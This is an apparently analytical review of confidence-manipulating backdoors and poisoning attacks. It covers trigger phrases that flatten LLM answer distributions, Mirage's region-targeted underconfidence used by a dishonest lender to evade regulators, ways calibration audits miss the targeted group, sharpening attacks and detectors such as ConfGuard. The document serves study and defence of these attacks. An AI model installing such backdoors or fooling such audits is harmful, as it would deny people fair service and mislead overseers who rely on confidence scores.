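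That control matters because odd text can flatten an answer distribution even when nobody has tampered with the model. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, altered harmless questions using methods borrowed from attacks on safety training, such as appending random characters to the prompt. They report that these changes spread out the answers of models without backdoors, and they use this effect to correct overconfidence. They tested models that reason at length and measured how often repeated answers agree, so the size of the effect may not carry over to letter probabilities. But "666" is also a short string of odd characters near the end of a prompt, so some of its effect on entropy could have the same cause. This is unlikely to explain a rate of 100%, but it could explain part of a much lower one.

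Zeng and colleagues present their result as a failure of calibration but report no expected calibration error (ECE). With the trigger, Llama3-8B answered 64.2% of the questions correctly. If the trigger had lowered its confidence to 0.20 on every question, the ECE would be 0.44. If it had lowered its confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, the ECE would be only 0.04, and the model would look better calibrated with the trigger than without it. The success rate could be 100% in both cases. For a system that defers to a person when confidence is low, the most useful figure would be the share of triggered questions on which confidence drops below the system's threshold.

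### Did the answers stay the same?

The paper's evidence that the trigger leaves answers unchanged is that it compares accuracy with and without the trigger. Accuracy can't show exactly how many answers changed, but it limits the possible number. An unchanged answer stays right or stays wrong, so if accuracy moves by 11.2 points, at least 11.2% of the answers must have changed.

The accuracies also put an upper limit on how many answers the inserted string could have changed. Llama3-8B got 62.6% of the questions right without the string and 64.2% with it. These add up to 126.8%, so it must have given the same correct answer both times on at least 26.8% of the questions. At most 73.2% of its answers could have changed.

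| Model, with the inserted string | Change in accuracy (points) | Fewest answers changed | Most answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | +1.6 | 1.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | −6.8 | 6.8% | 86.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −11.2 | 11.2% | 62.0% |
| Yi-34B | +3.0 | 3.0% | 49.4% |

The true numbers are probably much nearer the lower limits, since a model that changed most of its answers would be unlikely to keep nearly the same accuracy. But even the lower limits conflict with the abstract's claim that the backdoor doesn't affect the final output. Mistral changed its answer on at least one question in nine when the string was inserted. Some of these changes may come from the string rather than the training, but a worse answer affects the user the same way in either case.

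The near-ties that flattening produces are a likely cause. Yi's accuracy could instead have risen because the released code gives the correct answer extra probability in the target. But a change of 3 points is only 15 questions out of 500, so it could also be chance.

### New prompts and medical questions

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether the models attacked with "666" also reacted to it in new settings. In one test, they changed the instruction to a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step. In the other, they used multiple-choice questions based on the United States medical licensing exam, with four options instead of six. The table again gives accuracy without the trigger, accuracy with it, and the success rate, all in percent.

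| Model | Chain-of-thought prompt | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 61.4 → 62.8; success 100 | 62.8 → 59.4; success 100 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.4 → 56.0; success 100 | 63.8 → 49.0; success 98.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.6 → 68.2; success 76.8 | 46.5 → 44.4; success 57.2 |
| Yi-34B | 73.8 → 72.6; success 95.6 | 60.9 → 57.3; success 93.5 |

In three of the four models, the effect carried over almost completely. The paper's text gives 100% for all three with the chain-of-thought prompt, but its table gives 95.6% for Yi. Mistral was the exception both times. Its 57.2% rate on medical questions is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't identify the test behind each figure. If the rate comes from the entropy test, the trigger raised entropy on about 57% of questions, which is little better than chance. If it comes from the set-size test, it could reflect a real effect, because sets that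 didn't change size count as failures.

Mistral's backdoor may have depended more on the form of the training prompts than the other models' backdoors did. The model's accuracy on medical questions was also low, at 46.5%, so its answer distributions may already have been fairly flat, leaving less room to flatten them further. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it matters when interpreting their defence tests, which they ran only on Mistral.

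The attack failed in a different way on Qwen's medical questions. The trigger raised uncertainty on 98.7% of them, but accuracy fell from 63.8% to 49.0%, so at least one answer in seven changed. The attack was supposed to stay hidden by leaving answers unchanged, but anyone who compared the model's answers with and without the trigger would notice the difference.

The training taught the models to spread probability over the letters A to F, but the medical questions have only options A to D. A triggered model could therefore put some of its probability on E and F, which don't correspond to any answer. This wouldn't show up in the results if the researchers rescaled the probabilities over the four real letters, but the paper doesn't specify whether they did.

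The chain-of-thought result probably doesn't extend to models that write out their reasoning. For all four models, accuracy without the trigger was within 1.4 points of its value under the standard prompt, which suggests that the researchers still took the probabilities from the first token of the reply, before any reasoning. If so, the experiment shows that the trigger still works when the instruction is reworded, but not what would happen if a model reasoned for several hundred words after reading the trigger and before choosing a letter.

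### Limits, and what has followed

Zeng and colleagues name two obstacles to going beyond multiple choice. Uncertainty in free text has no settled definition, and existing methods of detecting uncertainty may not cope with complex output. They also acknowledge problems with multiple choice itself. They cite research which found that models favour certain option letters whatever the content, and other research on instruction-trained models in which the probabilities of the first token did not match the answer the model went on to write. The second finding matters for their attack because, if the model doesn't always write the letter with the highest probability, keeping the top answer fixed doesn't fully guarantee that users will read the same answer. They recommend testing models in settings closer to real use.

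The 2024 paper is a preprint marked as under review, and its third version, dated 19 July 2024, appears to be the latest. It links to released code. Zeng's list, *Publications and Preprints*, doesn't include its title, but does include a November 2025 conference paper, *Uncertainty Quantification for Multiple-Choice Questions is Just One-Token Deep*. Fourteen of the preprint's fifteen authors wrote the later paper, which Zeng's CV lists as five pages in the proceedings of CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management. Because of this overlap, it is probably the published successor to the preprint, although neither the list nor the CV connects the two.

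Nobody appears to have independently replicated the attack on a language model or extended it to newer or larger models. In a 2026 review, Biéchy and colleagues called the research on manipulating apparent uncertainty a small body of work and cited three papers, including the one by Zeng and colleagues. They describe all three as studies of adversarial prompting, a label that fits this attack only loosely because Zeng and colleagues had to train each model before the trigger would work. The direct evidence that a trigger phrase can flatten a language model's answer distribution therefore comes from one research group and four models from 2024 or earlier.

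## Lowering confidence for a chosen group of inputs

In the 2024 experiments, the backdoor stayed inactive until somebody put the right words into a prompt. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists style, syntax and logic, as well as inserted words, among the triggers that researchers have used on language models. A trigger could also be a kind of input, such as loan applications from one group of people. The ordinary contents of those applications would then activate the backdoor, without any special phrase.

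Mirage, the attack by Rabanser and colleagues whose loss was compared with Zeng's above, lowers confidence for inputs in a chosen region of the input space. It was tested on classifiers for image, tabular and synthetic data, not on language models.

### The owner as attacker

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a dishonest lender whose model abstains when unsure, which looks like a sensible precaution. The lender wants to avoid lending to a certain group, but refusing them openly could prompt a regulator to investigate. So it trains the model to be unsure about them, marks their applications "uncertain" and puts the applicants through a long, demanding review until many of them give up. A regulator who counts refusals finds fewer of them. An audit of accuracy doesn't reveal the change either, because the model's top answer about each applicant is as good as before, and the lender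 can still use those answers.

The attacker owns the model and chooses its training data, its loss and the threshold. A lender that runs its own software could mark the group "uncertain" with one line of ordinary code, or report a false confidence, without changing the weights. Changing the weights is worthwhile only if someone checks that the confidence really comes from the model. Rabanser and colleagues propose such a check, Confidential Guardian, in which the owner proves cryptographically that a fixed model produced the reported probabilities, without revealing the weights. A model trained with Mirage passes that part of the check because it does produce those probabilities, so the audit also has to measure calibration.

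### Building the switch by hand

The lemma from Rabanser and colleagues mentioned above concerns a switch that adds constants to a classifier's scores only when chosen input features lie within set bounds:

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) + c & \text{if } a_i < x_i < b_i \text{ for every chosen feature } i,\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of scores and $c$ is the list of constants. The lemma allows only constants of zero or more, but this doesn't limit the attacker, because adding 2 to one of two scores has the same effect on the softmax as subtracting 2 from the other.

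The construction uses neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero when it is not. Suppose the region is applicants between 25 and 35. Two small groups of neurons compute

$$\text{lower}(x) = \max(0, x-25) - \max(0, x-26), \qquad \text{upper}(x) = \max(0, 35-x) - \max(0, 34-x),$$

and another neuron combines them as $\max(0,\ \text{lower} + \text{upper} - 1)$.

| Age | Lower detector | Upper detector | Combined signal |
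|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 34.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Additional neurons carry the signal unchanged to the last layer, which multiplies it by the constants and adds the result to the scores. A region with several features needs one detector per feature, plus a step that requires all of them to be active. The proof omits that step, though it could reuse the same kind of combining neuron.

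The table also shows a small gap between the lemma and its proof. The output of such a network changes smoothly with its input, so it can't jump from no change to the full constants at exactly 25. The network always adds only part of the constants in a strip near each border. The builder can make the strip so narrow that nobody in a given dataset falls inside it, so the result holds in practice, but not exactly as the lemma states it.

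The lemma doesn't guarantee that the model's answer stays the same. Suppose two 30-year-old applicants each have a score of 0 for "will not repay". The first has a score of 3 for "will repay" (confidence 0.95) and the second has 2 (confidence 0.88). Adding 2.6 to "will not repay" lowers the first applicant's confidence to 0.60, but makes the model predict default for the second. To keep every answer the same, the constant has to be smaller than the smallest gap between the two scores in the region. If the lender adds only 1.9, the second applicant's answer stays the same, but a third applicant with a repayment score of 5 still has a confidence of 0.96, which would pass most thresholds. One constant can't lower everyone's confidence by the right amount, and finer control takes more neurons, so Mirage uses training instead.

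### Results on five classifiers

The researchers first trained an ordinary classifier, calibrated it, and then fine-tuned it with Mirage. They defined the region by a written rule where the data had suitable columns, and otherwise by examples alone. The five tasks were:

- **Synthetic points.** A small network sorts points on a plane into three classes. The region is a rectangle inside one class.
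- **CIFAR-100.** A network sorts small photographs into 20 broad categories, such as trees. The region is the willows, one of five kinds of tree.
- **UTKFace.** A network assigns faces to one of twelve age groups. The region is white men.
- **Credit.** A network predicts whether a borrower will repay. The region is people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who want a home-improvement loan.
- **Adult.** A network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The region is married people in professional specialty jobs.

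The table gives figures before and after the attack, with accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Region's share of test data | Accuracy, all inputs | Accuracy, region | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 5.31% | 97.62 → 97.58 | 100 → 100 | 0.033 → 0.091 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00% | 83.98 → 83.92 | 91.98 → 92.15 | 0.066 → 0.182 |
| UTKFace | 22.92% | 56.91 → 56.98 | 61.68 → 61.75 | 0.067 → 0.173 |
| Credit | 2.16% | 91.71 → 91.78 | 93.61 → 93.73 | 0.009 → 0.029 |
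| Adult | 8.39% | 85.02 → 84.93 | 76.32 → 76.25 | 0.011 → 0.023 |

Accuracy within the region is more informative than overall accuracy. Willows make up only 1% of the CIFAR-100 test images, so the model could get every one of them wrong and lose less than one point of overall accuracy. Accuracy within each of the five regions changed by less than 0.2 points, whereas the inserted string in the language-model study lowered accuracy by up to 11 points. As with Zeng's results, steady accuracy doesn't prove that every answer stayed the same. Mirage's tilt towards the correct label could also have corrected some wrong answers. But on UTKFace, where the model misclassified 38% of the white men, accuracy hardly rose, so new mistakes must have offset any corrections on new faces.

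Rabanser and colleagues repeated the attack on two more regions in each of the four real datasets and found similar drops in confidence. These regions included orchids, women, and loans above $20,000.

The ECE figures are harder to interpret. If the attack works perfectly, the region's confidence falls to the target and its accuracy stays the same, so the region should add to the ECE roughly its share of the data times the gap between its accuracy and the target confidence.

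| Dataset | Target confidence | ECE the region should add | ECE rise reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.43 | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.19 | 0.007 | 0.116 |
| UTKFace | 0.22 | 0.091 | 0.106 |
| Credit | 0.60 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| Adult | 0.55 | 0.018 | 0.013 |

UTKFace and Adult fit this estimate reasonably well, but CIFAR-100 is off by a factor of about sixteen. Even with the least favourable grouping, changing the confidence of 1% of the images can move ECE by at most 0.02, so most of the rise from 0.066 to 0.182 has to come from images that are not willows. Fine-tuning may have made the model overconfident about those images, but that alone can't explain the rise, because at 84% accuracy, complete certainty about every one of them would give an ECE of only about 0.17. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy. Either the attack changed confidence well outside its region, which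 would violate the requirement that clean inputs stay as they were, or something is wrong with the reported ECE.

### How far to lower confidence

The attacker sets the strength of the effect with $\varepsilon$, the extra probability that the target gives the correct label. The CIFAR-100 results show the trade-off in choosing $\varepsilon$. Overlap measures how much the confidence values for willow images mix with those for other images, from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical).

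| $\varepsilon$ | Target confidence | Accuracy on willows | ECE | Calibration error at the target confidence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 6.11% | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 0.19 | 92.15% | 0.182 | 0.585 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 92.21% | 0.128 | 0.157 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 92.29% | 0.068 | 0.122 | 0.26 |

A low $\varepsilon$ separates the willows sharply from other images, so a threshold can reject nearly all of them and few others. But it also leaves a group of answers with confidence near 0.19 that are mostly right, which stands out in a calibration chart. At $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the ECE is almost back to the clean model's 0.066, but the willows' confidence overlaps with that of images about which the model is genuinely uncertain. On UTKFace, the overlap at 0.8 is 0.91, so a threshold that rejected the white men would also reject many other people. Rabanser and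 colleagues found that $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well.

However, they don't report how many inputs fall below any particular threshold, which is what the lender would care about. A lender who abstains below 0.9 doesn't need to lower anyone's confidence to 0.19. The lender's best choice is the weakest effect that still gets the group under the threshold, which is also the hardest to detect. With only two possible answers, confidence can't go below 0.5, so there is little room to lower it anyway.

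In the top row of the table, accuracy on willows falls along with confidence, so a calibration check would find little, but an accuracy check on willows alone would immediately reveal the attack. Overall accuracy fell by 1.55 points in that run. The willows can account for only 0.86 of those points, another sign that the attack also affected other inputs.

### What a calibration audit can miss

In Confidential Guardian, the auditor supplies a reference set of inputs with known answers, and the owner runs the model on it. The protocol then groups the answers by confidence and reports whether accuracy and confidence differ by more than a set tolerance in any group. Checking each group separately is a good idea, because a region with 1% of the inputs can make up most of its confidence group even if it has little effect on ECE.

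Calibration error can reveal the attack only if the reference set contains the targeted region. A model can be perfectly calibrated on every applicant the auditor tested and still be badly underconfident about those left out. Rabanser and colleagues deleted a growing fraction of the region from the reference set and found the attack steadily harder to detect. In UTKFace, the region is white men, who are 23% of the full set and should add about 0.09 to the ECE. If the auditor's set is missing nine in ten of them, they make up only 2.9% of it and should add about 0.01. With the whole region removed, a little underconfidence remained, probably because the training also affected similar inputs just outside the region.

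An auditor who doesn't know the region can't be sure the reference set covers it. The protocol also lets the owner supply the reference set privately, which requires fewer resources, but a dishonest owner would know which inputs to leave out.

A positive result is also ambiguous. For ordinary models the paper suggests a tolerance of perhaps 0.01 to 0.03 on ECE, but three of its own five models exceeded 0.03 before the attack. The worst group is always at least as bad as the average, so an auditor who applied that tolerance to every group would have flagged those three models even before the attack. The researchers accept that a flag should prompt an investigation and proves nothing by itself. They estimate 333 seconds of computing per face on a laptop, or about 18 days for their UTKFace reference set, although several machines can share the work. The tabular models take less than a second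 per person.

Recalibrating the whole model wouldn't repair the damage. Rabanser (2025) shows in his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, that any adjustment that keeps confidence scores in the same order leaves the same inputs with the lowest scores. A lender that reviews the 5% of applications its model is least confident about would still review the same people.

### Is Mirage a backdoor?

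The case for calling it one can be set out in steps:

1. A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature.
2. The feature can occur naturally, without anyone adding it to the input.
3. The person who installs it can be the model's owner, and can do so by changing the loss instead of the data.
4. The behaviour can be a change in confidence that leaves the answer alone.
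5. Mirage fits this description, so it installs a backdoor.

Researchers disagree about whether a natural feature can be a backdoor trigger. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) allows it, defining a trigger as any property that separates one set of inputs from the rest. In one of its examples, a model classifies every review that mentions a certain name as positive. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines a backdoor as an attack in which the adversary modifies the input, and treats attacks on naturally occurring groups as a separate class. In one of its tests, 126 added training examples produced a 74% error rate on one group of CIFAR-10 images while accuracy elsewhere stayed similar. Mirage chooses its targets in a similar way, but it doesn't fit that class either, because Jagielski and colleagues assume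 an outsider who can only add training data and who wants the model to make mistakes.

A weaker objection to calling Mirage a backdoor is that it has no outside attacker and no poisoned data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov installed their backdoors through the code that computes the loss. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) use the term even though they assume that the adversary is the model's builder. Zeng's attacker also controls the training and needs a special loss, although that attack does add altered prompts.

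Rabanser and colleagues distinguish Mirage from backdoors, mainly because backdoors typically flip predictions while Mirage keeps the label and raises uncertainty. Older definitions support this distinction. Even Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who define backdoors most broadly, say that they produce incorrect outputs. But the same reasoning would exclude the attack by Zeng and colleagues, which everyone would recognize as a backdoor from its trigger phrase. If a distribution counts as an output, a confidence of 0.19 in answers that are right 92% of the time is an incorrect output.

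So the steps hold if confidence is part of a model's behaviour, and I think it is. Still, a backdoor without a secret phrase is easier to find, because a tester is unlikely to type an unknown phrase by accident but can check calibration group by group. However, a backdoor triggered by a phrase harms only the people whose prompts contain it, while one that targets a group affects every member from the first day of use, and they can't avoid it by rewording their applications.

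### From classifiers to language models

The lemma doesn't transfer directly to language models because it concerns numerical features in fixed positions, such as age or credit score. A phrase like "an applicant under 35" has no fixed position in a paragraph of text. A language model would have to learn the region through training, and three conditions would have to be met.

The model has to recognize the group from text, including text that only implies membership. Research on other backdoors suggests that an attacker could train a model to do this. Das and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to write negatively about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden, with the topic itself as the trigger. Another model rated the negativity of the responses from 0 to 1. With the strongest method in its basic form, the ratings rose from 0.13 to an average of 0.37, while accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed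 about the same. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on image and text classifiers and found that larger models were more vulnerable to attacks on a chosen subgroup. Both studies changed what the models said or predicted, and neither tried to change confidence alone.

The effect also has to be limited to the chosen group. The closest evidence comes from *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025), which describes language models trained to refuse harmless requests about men, the Democratic Party, gamers or lawyers. Llama2-7B refused about 90% of requests in the targeted categories and about 2% of the others. The training data repeated the refused requests with "male" replaced by "female" or "non-binary" and a normal answer, so that the model learned to react to the group and not to the question. This is a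 cruder version of the lender's aim, since the model denies service to a group. But a refusal is visible, and an aligned model has already been trained to refuse some requests.

Finally, the backdoor has to lower the probability of the model's answer without changing the answer, even though the correct letter varies from question to question. Zeng and colleagues came close to this with trigger phrases, though accuracy dropped on some models. Nobody appears to have tried it with a region of inputs in a language model. An experiment could borrow the swapped requests of Al Mamun and colleagues, asking the same question about a man and a woman and comparing the letter probabilities, with the original model as a control.

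## Sharpening the answer distribution

The attacks described so far, both those on language models and those by dishonest lenders, reduce a model's confidence. A trigger could also increase it. For example, a model might give its answer a probability of 0.55 on an ordinary question, but give the same answer a probability of 0.97 when the trigger is present. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that does this to a language model.

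The method of Zeng and colleagues would allow an attacker to sharpen the answer distribution. Their abstract describes moving the model's probabilities towards a distribution that the attacker chooses in advance, and the divergence term in their loss works with any target, but the targets in their experiments are always flat or nearly flat. A target with 0.97 on the original answer and 0.01 on each of the other three options would sharpen the distribution. The two terms of the loss would then no longer conflict, because both would widen the top answer's lead. The test of success would also have to count a fall in uncertainty rather than a rise.

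### The nearest experiments

The overconfidence attack by Obadinma and colleagues has the same aim but alters images at test time. For each image, a search raises $p_k$, the probability of the label the classifier originally chose, and stops once it passes 0.99. The search rejects any alteration that changes the label, so the answer is guaranteed to stay the same, which a training method can't ensure on new inputs.

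*Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that raises confidence through the training data instead. (The first author is Huimin Zeng, not the Qingcheng Zeng who led the 2024 study.) The attack targets an out-of-domain input, meaning one unlike the training data, such as a bird photograph given to a road-sign classifier. A model should have low confidence on such an input and reject it. The attack makes the model falsely confident in a region around one chosen input, so the model accepts that input. The poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so checking the labels reveals no mistakes. The researchers tested the attack on image benchmarks and on detecting COVID-19 misinformation, and report that it didn't degrade overall performance.

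This attack has no trigger. The attacker picks the input before training and doesn't need to alter it afterwards, but the effect is limited to that input and others close to it. Keeping the top answer also means little, because an out-of-domain input usually has no correct answer among the model's options.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that does try to keep the answer. It shrinks an image classifier's prediction sets for chosen test images, and its objective includes a term that preserves the predicted label. The attacker adds altered images to the training data without seeing the victim's model, using a separate model trained on similar data to compute the alterations. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the sets held 2.0 labels on average before the attack. Poisoning 2% of the training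 data shrank the sets for the targeted images by 48%, to about 1.04 labels, while random noise in the same share of the data shrank them by less than 32%. Li and colleagues also chart how often the predicted label stayed the same, and describe the consistency as high. This is probably the closest match to raising confidence by training while keeping the answer, but it too lacks a trigger. A set with one label also shows only that the other labels missed the cutoff, not how high the top probability went.

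In *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) heavily distort ordinary training images to imitate outliers, add a class-specific trigger to half of them, and keep the original labels. At test time, a second network finds the class that an outlier most resembles, and the attacker adds that class's trigger to make the classifier confident.

They measure the effect by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen normal image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen outlier. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a dataset of street scenes, these triggers alone took the AUC from 0.86 to 0.20, so most triggered outliers looked more certain than normal images did. (Another table in the paper gives 0.025 instead of 0.20 for what seems to be the same setting.)

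Their triggers carry more information than a phrase like "666" could, because the attacker chooses a different one depending on the class. To become more confident in the right letter in response to one fixed phrase, the model would have to learn to exaggerate whatever preference it already has.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a test-time attack in the other direction. Optimized words added to the system prompt lower the model's stated confidence by up to 29.5% and also change many of its answers.

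### High confidence as a side effect

Ordinary backdoors often make a model very confident, even if the attacker doesn't intend it, because cross-entropy against a single target keeps falling as the target's probability approaches one. The poisoned examples in a typical backdoor also share one target, so the model sees that target far more often than any other answer.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *ConfGuard* how much more often a model can train on a backdoor's target text than on any clean answer. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains for three passes, the model trains on the target text 3,000 times and on each clean answer three times. They found that the resulting models write the target text with very high probability on token after token, an effect they call sequence lock. The locked text has almost none of the branch points found in normal text,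 where several continuations are plausible and the top token's probability drops.

ConfGuard uses this effect to detect backdoors. It counts consecutive tokens whose probability exceeds 0.99 and stops the model when the count passes ten. The researchers tested it on three open models with five kinds of trigger: rare words, a sentence structure and three literary styles. The table gives percentages, averaged over the five triggers, for cases where the backdoor's target output was a command that downloads and runs a script.

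| Model | Social reasoning questions: caught / false alarms | Chat: caught / false alarms | Common-sense questions: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 / 1.7 | 99.3 / 5.3 | 97.0 / 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7 / 1.4 | 98.8 / 6.0 | 94.1 / 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 99.8 / 9.4 | 99.7 / 3.8 | 97.7 / 8.7 |

The detector also flagged nearly a fifth of Qwen's clean answers to common-sense questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen saw similar questions in its earlier training. High confidence can therefore have a harmless cause.

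The earlier evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Confidence Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) found that confidence on poisoned training images rose as they increased the poison rate. When the attack success rate reached 85%, average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned images and 0.92 on clean images with the same label. They then raised the poison rate for five attacks until each succeeded more than 95% of the time, and most poisoned images had clearly higher confidence than the clean ones.

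The pattern has exceptions. *PSBD* (2024) measured uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a classifier and recording how much its output varied. Under most attacks, the output varied much less on poisoned training images than on clean ones, but under one attack it varied slightly more. That attack had a poison rate of 1%, compared with 10% for the others, which fits the link between confidence and poison rate, but its design was also different.

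These results differ from sharpening that leaves the answer unchanged. In the ConfGuard experiments, the model ignored the question and wrote the attacker's text, so it was highly confident in a different answer. Entropy can fall equally far in both cases, so only comparing the top answers can distinguish them. ConfGuard wasn't designed for sharpening that leaves the answer unchanged, since a one-letter reply is too short to contain a run of more than ten tokens.

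Wang, Yao and colleagues' results include a partial example of true sharpening. Three of their five attacks add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so those images keep their labels. The classifier was unusually confident on most of them, but it had trained on those images. On new images from other classes, the same triggers change the answer.

### Which direction does more harm

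An answer-or-defer system might receive 1,000 triggered questions and use a model whose top answer is right on 800 of them. Without the backdoor, it might answer 700 questions and get 90% of those right, which leaves 70 wrong answers. If the trigger raises confidence enough to move every question across the threshold, the system answers all 1,000 and gives 200 wrong answers.

| | Right, answered | Wrong, answered | Right, deferred | Wrong, deferred |
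|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 630 | 70 | 170 | 130 |
| Full flattening | 0 | 0 | 800 | 200 |
| Full sharpening | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Flattening withholds 630 right answers that the system would have given. The maximum is 800, which occurs when the system would otherwise have answered everything. Sharpening releases 130 additional wrong answers. The maximum is 200, which occurs when the system would otherwise have deferred all of its mistakes.

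Whether flattening or sharpening is worse depends on how harmful a released mistake is. Suppose each deferral requires one review by a person who always finds the right answer, and each released mistake counts as $r$ reviews. Flattening then adds up to 1,000 reviews and sharpening to $200r$, so the two are equal when $r$ is 5. When $r$ is 3, the total is 510 without the backdoor, 1,000 with flattening and 600 with sharpening. When $r$ is 8, the totals are 860, 1,000 and 1,600.

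For a model with accuracy $a$, the two costs are equal when $r = 1/(1-a)$. The balance shifts quickly as accuracy rises.

| Accuracy on triggered questions | Most right answers withheld by flattening | Most wrong answers released by sharpening | Reviews per mistake at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 2 |
| 80% | 800 | 200 | 5 |
| 95% | 950 | 50 | 20 |
| 99% | 990 | 10 | 100 |

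With a highly accurate model, flattening does more damage than sharpening unless mistakes are very harmful. A wrong tag on a news headline might be less bad than one review, while a missed diagnosis could be far worse than a hundred. The comparison depends on the model's accuracy on the triggered questions, which may be much lower than its accuracy on a general benchmark. Mistral got 44.4% of the triggered medical questions right in the 2024 experiments, so full sharpening would release 556 wrong answers per thousand questions.

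Sharpening does less harm if the model is already overconfident. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, for example, the Qwen model that Mariya tested on English medical questions would probably give many of its wrong answers without any backdoor, so a trigger would raise fewer additional ones above the threshold.

Obadinma and colleagues assume that attacks on calibration usually do the most harm by lowering confidence, because good classifiers tend to be both accurate and confident. The table supports this when mistakes do little harm. One of their defences therefore raises low confidence scores. This could help against flattening, but it can't undo sharpening and might itself push doubtful answers over the threshold.

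They also cite user studies in which people relied more on an AI system when it showed high confidence, and a few confident mistakes were enough to damage their trust and performance. So sharpening could mislead the people who read the scores as well as the software that acts on them. Operators are also less likely to notice sharpening than flattening, because sharpening shortens the queue of deferred questions instead of lengthening it.

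ECE doesn't reflect these differences in harm. On the 1,000 questions above, with four options each, lowering every confidence to just over 0.25 gives an ECE of almost 0.55, and raising every confidence to 1 gives 0.20. Flattening therefore gives an ECE nearly three times as high, however harmful a mistake is. Obadinma and colleagues prove that the highest possible ECE for a classifier with accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes is $1 - q/K$, which is 0.80 here. To reach this maximum, an attacker has to raise confidence on every wrong answer and lower it on every right one. In the deferral system, that would release all 200 mistakes and withhold all 800 right answers. An attacker who disturbs inputs at test time can tell which answers are wrong by looking up the correct labels. A backdoor would need the model to recognize its own mistakes on new questions, and it can do that only in part.

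Systems that show a person a set of possible answers have a similar trade-off. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) calls sets coverage reliable if an attacker can't remove options from them, and size reliable if an attacker can't add any. If a model is 80% accurate and its sets normally contain the right answer 90% of the time, full sharpening leaves only the top answer in each set, so the right answer is missing from 100 more sets per thousand. Full flattening never excludes the right answer, but the sets no longer help anyone find it.

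### Is sharpening easier to train?

Sharpening is arguably easier than flattening because ordinary fine-tuning already raises confidence in the labelled answer. If a training example has a single label $a$, the loss is $-\ln p_a$, and its slope with respect to the score of $a$ is $-(1-p_a)$. The size of this slope is 0.45 when the model gives the label a probability of 0.55, but only 0.03 when it gives it 0.97. Training therefore raises confidence most on the questions where the model was in doubt, which are the ones a deferral system would send to a person. An attacker would seem to need no special loss, only triggered questions labelled with the model's own answers. Sharpening also widens the top answer's lead, so small training errors are less likely to change the answer than when flattening leaves the options nearly tied.

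Taghavi and Mirzaei's experience with images supports this. They also wanted triggers that lower confidence, and they state that adding such a trigger to images under their usual labels made the classifier more confident instead. To get the opposite effect, they put each poisoned image into the training data $K$ times, once under each of the $K$ labels. The average loss over those copies is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln p_i = D(U \,\|\, p) + \ln K,$$

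which is the flattening term from the 2024 study plus a constant. So an attacker can flatten a classifier's output with ordinary labels and an ordinary loss, but all except one of the $K$ copies are mislabelled, and nothing in the labels favours the original answer. On the street scenes, Taghavi and Mirzaei report a classification accuracy of 90.5% without triggers and 79.3% with them.

The argument gives less reason to expect the effect to be confined to triggered inputs. Single labels raise confidence on clean questions too, and training does not push the model to use the trigger if becoming more confident everywhere lowers the loss just as well. The result would be an overconfident model, not a backdoor. To prevent that, the attacker would have to keep the clean distributions fixed, which would require control of the loss after all. In the image experiments, poisoned and clean training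 data differed only slightly, at 0.95 and 0.92.

Sequence lock is also weaker support than it first appears. Memorizing one sentence after seeing it thousands of times doesn't show that a model can learn to put more confidence in whichever answer it would already give.

An experiment could test whether single labels alone install a backdoor by fine-tuning three copies of one language model on the same questions. The first copy would train on the model's own answers, with the trigger in half of the prompts. The second would train on the same answers without the trigger, to measure how much fine-tuning itself raises confidence. The third would train towards a flat target on the triggered half. The researchers would then test all three copies and the original model on new questions, with and without the trigger, and compare results question by question to count how many doubtful answers crossed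 a deferral threshold and how many top answers changed. If the first copy's confidence rose about as much on clean questions as on triggered ones, single labels alone would not have installed a backdoor.

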